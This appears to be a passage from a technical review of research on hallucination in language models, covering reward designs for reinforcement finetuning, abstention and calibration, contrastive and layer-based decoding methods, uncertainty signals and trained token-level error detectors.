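In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether rewarding only right answers makes models less willing to abstain. They trained four small models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then gave them questions that have no answer because information is missing or contradictory. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

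Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems written by people. After training, it did so for 8%, and the other three models did so for 1% or less. This is better evidence than a comparison of two companies' products, because the researchers controlled the training and tested each model before and after it.

In one problem that shows how the error arises, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting at 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The unanswerable version omits the starting number. A model with ordinary training invented the premise that there were 18 numbers, then used valid algebra to conclude that the erased one was 37.

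As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The model receives a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mix, in percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
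|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable word problems | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 79 | 0 → 4 |
| Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 1 → 70 | 16 → 35 |
| Accuracy, school maths (GSM8K) | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 83 → 79 | 80 → 80 |
| Accuracy, competition maths (AMC 23) | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 15 → 12 | 57 → 47 |

The three larger models improved greatly, with a modest loss of accuracy on answerable problems. The smallest needed a 30% share of unanswerable problems before it abstained reliably. Larger shares reduced accuracy more. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45%. Accuracy counts a needless "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from needless abstention. Some of it likely did, because a manual check found that about 13% of the problems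 o3-mini altered were not validly unanswerable, and the reward teaches models to abstain on those too.

The factual results are less impressive than they look. All five tests with answerable questions were about maths, so a model that replied "I don't know" to everything except maths problems would have scored 100% on the factual test. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge would need to be tested on answerable factual questions as well. The reward also gives no credit for abstaining on an answerable problem that the model can't solve. It trains the model to abstain when a question is defective, but a lawyer who asks about an obscure but real case needs the model to abstain when it can't answer correctly.

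### Questions about facts

OpenAI's 2025 figures started the public argument. PersonQA, the company's internal test, covers publicly known facts about people. The table gives the percentages from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025).

| Test and measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47 | 49 | 20 |
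| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44 | 51 | 79 |

OpenAI attributes o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models know less. It says o3 makes more claims than o1, and so gets more right and more wrong. The numbers fit that explanation. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 attempted 63% of PersonQA and o3 attempted 92%. Per 100 questions, o3 abstained 29 fewer times than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The share of attempts that were wrong also rose, from 25% to 36%. o1 is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.7 times the benefit of a right one, as it surely is in a court filing.

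These figures are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because OpenAI trained all three models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI wrote that finding the cause of the results would take more research. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the company seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

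Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with versions that do not reason. They grouped the pairs by training method and measured accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, giving the models no documents or search. The table shows percent accuracy for the non-reasoning version, then the reasoning one.

| Training | Pair | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
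|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B, GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base, GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-Base, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
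| | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation only | Qwen2.5-14B, R1-distilled version | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, R1-distilled version | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, R1-distilled version | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B, R1-distilled version | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

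All four models with both kinds of training did better on both tests, while the other eight did worse on at least one. Yao and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds reduces hallucination and that either alone increases it. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. The Qwen3-32B row compares one model in two modes, so it measures the effect of thinking, not training. The DeepSeek and smaller GLM rows start from models that had already been through some other training, because the researchers could not run or obtain the raw versions. Only the larger GLM pair compares a raw model with its reasoning version, which scored 0.6 points higher on SimpleQA and 2.7 higher on TriviaQA. The companies also used different data and rewards, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for.

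A lower accuracy score need not mean more hallucination, because accuracy also falls when a model abstains more often, as happened with Qwen3-8B in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Some failures in Yao and colleagues' study were also not false statements. When asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same invented quotation in its reasoning trace and never gave an answer. Such repetition appeared in 17.8% of the model's failures on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for the larger GLM reasoning model. The final answer did not match the trace in a further 4.6% of DeepMath-Zero's failures, compared with 1.0% for GLM.

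Yao and colleagues also measured calibration on TriviaQA, defining a model's confidence as the share of ten answers that matched the most common one. The larger GLM model's calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120, while DeepMath-Zero's rose by 0.042 and Qwen3-14B's by 0.073. This suggests that some training methods make the consistency of a model's answers a worse guide to whether they are right.

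They also report that training on imitation or reinforcement alone removes information about uncertainty from the hidden states. Their evidence comes from probes trained to predict whether an answer would be right. This result needs checking because nine of the ten probe accuracies in the paper are identical to the model's own accuracy on TriviaQA, and one is 15.5%, far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no task.

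Li and Ng reached a different conclusion about the same two DeepSeek models in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025). They compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, and QwQ-32B and several distilled models with their counterparts, and found much more hallucination in the reasoning models on three benchmarks. The studies may disagree because they used different tasks. Some of Li and Ng's rates count false judgments by the model rather than wrong answers to trivia questions. Hu and colleagues treat the effect of combined training as unsettled.

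Longer answers may contain more errors. Chen and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more than selected counterparts when writing long factual answers. But Yu and colleagues point out that the models also differed in how much detail they gave, and a more detailed answer contains more claims that can be wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reasoning models do better on complex tasks but can hallucinate more on simple ones that need no reasoning.

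### What developers report about newer models

Hallucination rates did not keep climbing after o3. According to OpenAI figures reported by the news site Aigazine, the share of incorrect claims by thinking models in ChatGPT-like conversations was 1.1% for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. The site describes the improvement as 30 to 40%, but GPT-5.2's share of incorrect claims was 27% lower than GPT-5's and 47% lower than GPT-5.1's. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the approach to safety as largely the same for all three models, so rates can move in either direction without a major change in approach.

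These rates are far below o3's 33% on PersonQA, but the tests are very different. PersonQA is designed to provoke hallucination with questions about people. The newer test uses prompts that resemble everyday conversations, and an AI grader that can search the web checks the responses.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one subsection, on cases that users had flagged. Testing these cases is a sensible way to check whether known failures recur. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably misses many convincing ones, such as a real paper cited for a claim it does not contain. Fortune (2026) reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised the card for not always explaining its evaluations properly, and that they mentioned the internal hallucination benchmark.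 OpenAI also stated in its announcement that each score was the highest at any level of effort, so a customer who uses one fixed level may get worse results.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The next day, *跑分狂飙，实测翻车* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, reported that developers who tried the model had found more hallucination, despite its strong benchmark scores. Such complaints are an early warning, but they can't show how often the model hallucinates.

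The AA-Omniscience results for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are more useful for comparing models across companies. They show that strong current models differ greatly in how often they abstain rather than answer.

None of these figures isolates the effect of reasoning training, because the models also differ in size, in factual knowledge and in whether they can search. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra attributes the model's gains in alignment (how well it keeps to its intended behaviour) to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. The same card warns against comparing its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because graders and datasets also change. A newer model with fewer errors shows that a company can train models to reason without making them hallucinate more overall, but not that the reasoning training caused the improvement.

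### Rewarding the steps and the claims

If a reward for right answers encourages unsupported ones, an obvious remedy is to reward something else as well. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* attributes most of the errors in a sample of 200 to incorrect reasoning steps, and proposes to reward the factuality of each step. In its simplest form, such a reward might be

reward = 1 if the final answer is right, plus λ × the share of steps that the evidence supports

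where λ sets how much the steps count. A lucky guess after a false step then earns less than a right answer after true ones. Methods that score each step separately can also discourage the false step without discouraging the rest of the trace.

The result of this training depends on which errors the checker catches. Yu and colleagues note that a fact checker can miss an invalid inference between true statements, while a logic checker can miss a false premise. A checker that makes the same factual errors as the model will not catch them. Rewarding supported steps might also teach a model to write short traces full of statements that are easy to support, so an evaluation should count how many questions the model still answers correctly.

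Long answers need a reward that balances accuracy against detail. Chen and colleagues combine factual precision, detail and relevance, as Wang and colleagues describe. For an answer with T claims, of which F have support, one way to write such a reward is

reward = F/T + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × relevance

Rewarding precision alone would favour an answer with one safe claim. The second term rewards additional supported claims, and the relevance term stops the model from padding the answer with true but irrelevant statements.

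Suppose one answer has 5 claims, all supported, and an equally relevant one has 20 claims, 18 of them supported. With natural logarithms and λ = 0.1, the longer answer scores slightly higher (1.19 against 1.18, leaving out relevance). With λ = 0.05, the shorter one scores higher (1.09 against 1.05). The developer's choice of λ therefore determines whether 13 extra supported claims outweigh two unsupported ones. A doctor and a travel writer would probably choose different values. A lower hallucination rate after such training improves correctness only if the model has not achieved it by leaving out supported claims that the reader needed.

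### Rewarding confidence and abstention

A calibration reward asks for a confidence score with each answer. RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, subtracts a penalty known as the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the stated confidence is 0.9, and −0.01 if it is 0.1. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first c, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

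This reward does not directly reduce coverage. Since p² is never negative, an abstention that earned zero would never beat an answer. The model keeps answering, and the user decides which answers are too uncertain to act on. A lawyer, for example, could still be shown the wrong holding of a case, marked with 40% confidence. The confidence scores are useful only if they separate right answers from wrong ones on the user's own kind of question, and if the user looks at them.

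TruthRL trains a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose the same scores for a confidence threshold of 50%, meaning that the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. As the table of eight responses showed, this reward makes training favor an abstention over a wrong answer.

The three-way reward can cut errors sharply without adding any right answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on 50 questions, 40% on another 30 and 10% on the last 20. If it answers everything, it gets about 59 right and 41 wrong. If it follows the reward perfectly, it answers only the first 50, and gets about 45 right and 5 wrong. Wrong answers fall by 88%, but the user loses 14 right ones. This is probably a good exchange for a drug dose, but it may not be for a search through leads that someone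 will check anyway.

Yu and colleagues judge that several compatible findings support the idea that rewards favour answering over abstaining, but that the decisive experiment has yet to be done. In that experiment, researchers would train copies of one model with different rewards, keep the data, computing budget and evaluation the same, and repeat the runs with several random seeds. They would then count hallucinations, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions.

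### Comparing thinking with a direct answer

MARGO, the method that Wang and colleagues developed after finding that thinking spoils some right answers, keeps a simple reward but changes what the model competes against. In ordinary GRPO for a reasoning model, all the responses to a question include a trace, so a mediocre trace can look good next to worse ones. MARGO samples six responses with thinking and two without, and compares all eight. The advantage of a thinking response, before the division, becomes

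(reward − average for thinking) + 0.25 × (average for thinking − average for direct answers)

The 0.25 is the share of direct answers in the group. A right answer earns +1 and anything else −1, plus 0.05 for correct formatting. Suppose both direct answers are right and three of the six thinking responses are wrong. Leaving out the formatting bonus, the average reward is 0 with thinking and 1 without, so every thinking response loses 0.25. The reward for a right one falls from 1 to 0.75, and for a wrong one from −1 to −1.25. On a question where thinking helps, thinking responses gain reward instead.

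Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on about 5,700 trivia questions each, chosen because thinking made a clear difference to the answer. The table shows average percentage accuracy with thinking on six tests of factual questions.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary GRPO, same questions | MARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 | 23.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.6 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

The middle column separates the effect of the mixed groups from the effects of extra training and of the chosen questions, which makes this a fairer test than most. The mixed groups added about two points. The models' average score on three maths competitions also rose, by 0.5 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger, so the models became more factual without getting worse at mathematical reasoning. But with randomly chosen trivia questions, MARGO did no better on average than no extra training,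 so the choice of questions was essential.

The gains on SimpleQA are hard to interpret. The larger model's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on SimpleQA Verified but by only 0.8 on the original test. Since the verified set has 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions, the model gave about 44 more right answers on that set but only 34 more on the full test. Corrections to the verified set or chance differences between runs may explain the mismatch, but the larger gain still warrants caution.

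MARGO also doesn't encourage abstention. Its grader can label a reply "not attempted", but both the reward and the published accuracy count that as wrong. The models answered more questions correctly, but the results don't show whether they also gave fewer wrong answers. Some of the gain could come from attempting questions they would previously have declined, and checking this would require a count of abstentions.

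### A matched test of harm

Yu and colleagues propose a strict test of whether better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. They compare a model that has received some change, such as a training method or a thinking mode, with a control that has not. ΔR is the resulting change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, with higher scores better for both. The change has a joint adverse effect if

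ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and loss that matter, fixed in advance. A training experiment must start both versions from the same model and keep everything else about the training the same. An experiment on thinking must keep the model and its other settings fixed. Both need the same questions and graders for the two versions, and enough data to rule out chance.

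Suppose both margins are 2 points, and training raises a maths score by 6 points and lowers factual accuracy by 3. These estimates meet the definition. But if the uncertainty interval for the factual loss runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points, the study has not shown that the loss is greater than 2 points.

Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources, and none established such an effect. The result was the same when they dropped the requirements for margins and statistical uncertainty, so the main obstacle is the design of the studies. Yao and colleagues' 12 pairs differ in data, rewards and training algorithm at once, and the study did not measure reasoning ability separately. Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of thinking but measured it in tokens, which don't measure ability. Li and Ng's method changes the training for reasoning and for factuality together.

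Shi and colleagues' experiment comes closer, since it followed the same models through a known training run. But it mainly found that the models became less likely to abstain on defective questions, which is different from getting more facts wrong. Apart from the models trained on unanswerable problems, it also had no comparison group that received the same training with a different reward for reasoning.

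The absence of a positive result does not show that reasoning training is harmless. A study that never measured reasoning and factuality together could not have passed the test, even if the harm was large. A small study could also miss a real loss because its results were too uncertain. Yu and colleagues describe their result as being about how researchers design and report studies. Their collection covers only part of the literature up to August 2026. To show that a method is safe in this respect, a study would have to meet the same conditions and rule out any factual loss larger than the chosen margin.

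The test also deliberately excludes some harms that matter to users, such as a loss of factuality caused by a training method that did not improve reasoning, or by data that a company changed at the same time. A hospital that buys the model gets all of these changes together, so it needs to know the finished product's error rate on the kinds of questions it will ask.

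## Token-level methods: changing or checking each word as it is written

Token-level methods don't change a model's parameters. Most need the probability of every candidate token, and some need values computed inside the model, so they suit engineers who run an open-weight model better than chatbot users.

Changing how a model chooses tokens can make it follow a document more closely. The evidence that this makes its answers from memory more accurate is much weaker, especially for recent models.

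### Comparing two predictions

Contrastive decoding makes two predictions for each token. One is the preferred prediction, and the other is a reference that lacks something useful, such as the document. In the general form that Huang gives, each candidate token w gets the score

score(w) = a × log p₊(w) − b × log p₋(w)

where p₊ is the token's probability in the preferred prediction, p₋ is its probability in the reference, and a and b are weights. A token rises if the preferred prediction makes it more likely than the reference does. The program then picks the token with the highest score, or turns the scores into probabilities and samples from them.

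The subtraction can rank a nonsensical token above a sensible one. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 in the preferred prediction and 0.0000001 in the reference. With natural logarithms and weights of 2 for the preferred prediction and 1 for the reference, it scores 2.3. A token with a probability of 0.4 in both scores only −0.9. Many versions therefore set a plausibility limit, which admits only tokens whose preferred probability is at least some fraction, often a tenth, of the highest one.

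This limit also restricts what the method can correct. If the top token has a probability above about 0.91, all the others together have less than 0.09, so none reaches a tenth of the top probability. The program then has to keep the top token, even if it is wrong.

### With and without the document

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, in which the reference is the same model without the document. In their example, a model reads that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers that Argentina has won twice, because its training data predates the 2022 win. The weights are 1 + s and s, where s is the strength of the contrast, so a strength of 1 gives weights of 2 and 1.

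Suppose a user asks who runs an agency and supplies a document that names Jones, but the model's training data named Smith. The probabilities below are invented.

| Candidate | Probability with the document | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 log 0.40 − log 0.60 ≈ −1.32 |
| Jones | 0.35 | 0.10 | 2 log 0.35 − log 0.10 ≈ 0.20 |

The document has raised the probability of "Jones" from 0.10 to 0.35, but "Smith" is still slightly more likely, so a model that takes the most likely token would answer "Smith". Applying the contrast at any strength above about 0.08 changes the answer to "Jones".

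Suppose instead that the document is wrong and Smith runs the agency. The four probabilities can be the same as before, and the formula doesn't account for which name is true, so the method picks Jones again. This makes the answer more faithful to the document but replaces a true answer with a false one.

NQ-Swap, one of the main tests of context-aware decoding, rewards this behaviour. It takes passages that answer a question, replaces the answer with another name of the same type, and counts the replacement as correct. LLaMA-30B, an early model from Meta, got 9.6% of these questions right with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. With the original passages, its score rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. The larger of two FLAN-T5 models, which Google trained to follow instructions, gained only 4.1 percentage points on the altered passages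 and lost 3.0 on the original ones.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) found a similar trade-off in six newer models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary sampling, context-aware decoding raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradict what models have usually memorised, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. On the ordinary passages, it also gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that sampling had answered correctly. At these rates, the method raises the overall average only if more than about one passage in five contradicts the model's memory. Neither kind of passage is much like a patient's file, because the model should have no memorised facts about the patient to override.

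Lee and colleagues traced part of the damage to the reference prediction, which leaves out both the passage and the instruction to use it, so the usual contrast changes two things at once. They changed each separately and found that swapping in an unrelated passage typically affected the model's predictions 22 times as much as reversing the instruction. The instruction mattered mainly where the passage contradicted the model's memory. Their method therefore contrasts the instruction strongly and the passage weakly, which requires three predictions per token instead of two. It gained 7.2 points on the contradicting passages and 0.8 on the ordinary ones, and made 3.7% of the right answers wrong. When the passage did not contain the answer and the model was instructed to reply "unknown", the method raised the share of such replies only from 44.1% to 50.0%.

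### Earlier layers and weakened models

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) needs no document because it takes its reference from an earlier layer of the model itself. The step that turns the final layer's hidden states into token probabilities can also be applied to earlier layers, which gives a provisional prediction at each. When a model has to name the capital of Washington State, for example, "Seattle" may be about equally likely at every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in the later ones. DoLa subtracts the earlier layer's log probability from the final layer's, which favours "Olympia". For each token, it compares a preselected group of earlier layers and uses the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.

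This works only if late growth in probability is a sign of truth. Huang objects that it can equally reflect a mistake in which the model is growing more confident. A different team, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), found support for that objection in *The Alignment Paradox*. Late growth did not distinguish right from wrong answers among those that Mistral-7B gave with at least 95% confidence. In both groups, the top token had almost no lead over the runner-up for the first 85% of the layers, then pulled far ahead in the last few.

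*SLED* also compares the final layer with earlier ones. It uses the differences to estimate which way the final scores should move and adjusts them in that direction, rather than simply subtracting one layer's prediction.

Other methods deliberately weaken the model to get a reference to contrast with the original. DeCoRe switches off retrieval heads, the components that fetch information from earlier tokens, and adjusts the strength of the contrast based on the model's uncertainty. Huang warns that a weakened model may also lose ordinary language skills, in which case the contrast partly favors good grammar.

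*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) weakens the model by blocking its attention to punctuation in the earliest layers and, separately, to content words in the middle ones. In the paper's example, a model that correctly names baseball as Japan's most popular sport answers "Sumo" when its attention is blocked in this way. The method contrasts the normal prediction with each weakened one and averages the results.

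Contrastive decoding with abstention adds a prediction from a prompt that tells the model to abstain. If z stands for the scores that each prompt gives to the candidate tokens, the combined scores are

z = w_m × z(memory) + w_d × z(document) + (1 − w_m − w_d) × z(abstain)

The weight w_m depends on the model's confidence without the document, and w_d on its confidence with the document, each compared with prompts that have no content. If the model is unsure in both cases and the weights are 0.1 and 0.2, the abstention prompt gets the remaining 0.7 and will probably decide the answer. Huang notes that these weights don't show whether a source is true, so a convincing but false document can still determine the answer. The method can also lower the error rate without adding any right answers, so it needs to be compared with other methods when they answer the same share of questions.

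### Choosing an answer and writing one

Many of the published gains come from multiple-choice tests, in which the model writes nothing. The evaluator supplies several answers, uses the new scores to calculate the probability of each, and checks whether a true answer ranks above the false ones. But when a lawyer asks a question, the model has to write an answer without a list of candidates.

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa both ways on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The table gives percentages for Meta's original LLaMA models without and with DoLa. In the free-text test, another model judged the answers.

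| Model | Multiple choice: best answer first | Free text: not truthful | Free text: true and informative | Free text: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 69.6 → 57.9 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 61.2 → 51.2 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 37.5 → 43.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 49.8 → 45.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

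With DoLa, the two smaller models gave fewer false answers in free text even though they abstained slightly less, which looks like a real improvement in correctness. The 33-billion-parameter model mostly answered more often. It gave 17.4 more true and informative answers per 100 questions, but also 6.1 more false ones. DoLa therefore made it worse for any use in which a false answer does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as a true and informative one does good.

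These results have not held up well on later models. When Wu and colleagues ran DoLa on LLaMA 2-7B, it scored within 0.1 points of greedy decoding on three sets of free-text questions. On FACTOR, which asks a model to pick the true continuation of a passage, Llama 3-8B's score fell from 67.0% to 55.5% with DoLa and to 64.0% with SLED. Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have found the best settings for DoLa and SLED.

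Huang and colleagues were also promoting their own method, but it works during training. They tested five existing remedies on 4,422 factual questions. Llama 3-8B-Instruct had given 324 wrong answers to these questions with at least 95% confidence.

| Remedy | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Voting over ten samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Telling the model to express uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
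| Asking the model to review its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Rejecting answers with high entropy (widely spread token probabilities) | 4.8% | 97.0% |

DoLa did best, but it removed only 27 confident errors. It also lost about 60 right answers, assuming the model had answered about half of the questions correctly, as a similar version did on a larger set. The plausibility limit may partly explain this poor result, because it prevents DoLa from changing any token with a probability above 0.91.

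LayerCake's own free-text results are better. LLaMA 2-7B's "exact match" score rose from 41.1% with greedy decoding to 51.1% on TriviaQA, and from 18.2% to 21.6% on Natural Questions. But Wu and colleagues also report F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and F1 on TriviaQA rose only from 40.1% to 45.5%. An answer that matches exactly has an F1 of 100%, so average F1 cannot normally be lower than exact match, as it is here. The paper probably counts any response that contains the right answer as a match. That would favour longer responses and might account for some of the ten-point gain.

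Experiments on models that describe images suggest another reason for caution. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* found that sampling with only the plausibility limit, and no contrast, did as well as several contrastive methods. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. Most of the gain came from the limit, which brings random sampling closer to greedy decoding as it gets stricter. The contrast itself made words for absent objects more likely about as often as it made them less likely, and random noise of a similar size worked at least as well. These findings may not apply to every method for text, but any method compared with random sampling should also be compared with sampling under the limit alone. LayerCake avoids the problem because it was compared with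 greedy decoding.

### Checking tokens during writing

Token-Guard, from Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, checks candidate tokens before accepting them. Each candidate gets the score

0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × probability

The program measures similarity by comparing the candidate's hidden state with the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far. It accepts the best candidate that scores at least 0.4. It then groups accepted tokens into segments, scores the segments in a similar way, and rewrites weak spots up to three times. If the assembled answer still scores too low, the program returns "cannot answer".

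The token score measures how well a word fits the text, not whether it is true. Suppose in the sentence about sotorasib, "C" and "D" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and both have a similarity of 0.9. They score 0.78 and 0.66, so both pass, and the program picks "C", as greedy decoding would. If the model had given "D" the higher probability, the program would have picked the wrong mutation.

Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard on seven sets of questions, most of which come with a passage. Llama 3.1-8B averaged an F1 of 28.3% on its own, 34.7% with the best competing method and 51.0% with Token-Guard. Qwen3-8B averaged 44.3%, 45.8% and 54.0%. These are large gains in free text, but F1 does not distinguish a false answer from an abstention, and it rewards answers in the expected format.

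Both problems appear in one of the paper's examples, a question about how many yards the American football player Frank Gore scored in the first half. The passage mentions a 61-yard scoring run and 148 rushing yards in total. Token-Guard answered 61, which is correct. Two other methods answered 148 and three replied that the passage did not give enough information, and all five scored zero.

Token-Guard also starts with a prompt that tells the model to rely on the passage and answer in a set format. On two of the question sets, removing this prompt lowered average F1 from 56.2% to 43.9%, and removing the token check lowered it to 37.3%. So the token check seems to matter, but some of the improvement comes from ordinary instructions. Zhu and colleagues found smaller gains on medical questions and acknowledge that the method can't make up for missing knowledge.

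### Uncertainty as an alarm

A simpler approach is to leave the text unchanged and warn the reader about doubtful parts. The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. A low probability on the last letter of "KRAS G12D" would be a useful warning, but a word can also have a low probability because another would do as well, such as "targets" instead of "inhibits".

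Averaging token probabilities over an answer can hide a low probability on the token that carries the fact. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and that token has 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.88, which looks fairly safe.

Token probabilities also become less reliable when developers turn a base model into an assistant, as Kalai and Vempala expected. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their assistant versions on about 22,000 factual questions. The assistants gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, partly because they were more confident in general, including when they were right. But among all answers with at least 95% confidence, the share that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the assistants.

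Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024, looks for disagreement between whole answers. The program asks the same question several times and groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "KRAS G12C" and "the G12C mutant of KRAS" count as one. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

Suppose ten answers about sotorasib include six for G12C, three for G12D and one for another protein. The entropy is 0.90, which suggests that the model is unsure. The entropy is zero if all ten answers give G12C, but also if all ten give G12D, which is wrong. The method can therefore catch confabulations but not consistent errors.

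Assistants often seem to repeat their confident errors when asked again. Huang and colleagues took each question that the assistants had answered wrongly with at least 95% confidence and asked it ten more times. In 68.4% of cases, the assistants repeated the same false name. The researchers also tested semantic entropy by measuring how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. This happened 78% of the time for base models but only 51% for assistants, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The test was part of their analysis of very confident errors, where there is little disagreement to detect, so semantic entropy may do better across all of a model's answers.

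### Detectors trained on marked text

Another option is to train a separate model to find errors in finished text. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a family of such detectors called TokenHD. They count faulty logic and wrong intermediate results as hallucinations, as well as false statements. TokenHD uses only the question and the text of the answer, unlike the probes that read a model's hidden states.

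The training data began with GPT-4o-mini's solutions to maths problems. Four other models marked the passages they thought were wrong, and another step matched each marked passage to the exact words of the solution. The researchers then combined the marks into a score for each token, giving more weight to the models that agreed best with two stronger ones, GPT-5 and o3. The weighted labels scored 78.2% for accuracy on faulty solutions, compared with 60.2% for a plain average. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models to predict the scores. Because few tokens are wrong, they gave the wrong ones extra weight so that a detector couldn't do well by marking every token as correct.

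Accuracy here means token-level F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. On faulty solutions to a standard set of maths problems, the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 63.6%, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times larger, scored 55.1%. The largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, scored 64.6% and correctly left 98.7% of the tokens in sound solutions unflagged. At that rate, a sound solution of 500 tokens would contain six or seven false alarms on average. GPT-5 and o3 also produced the labels used for scoring, so these scores partly measure agreement with those models, although human raters gave the labels an average of 4.6 out of 5.

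The detector was less accurate on text unlike its training data. The table gives F1 for the largest version on faulty solutions.

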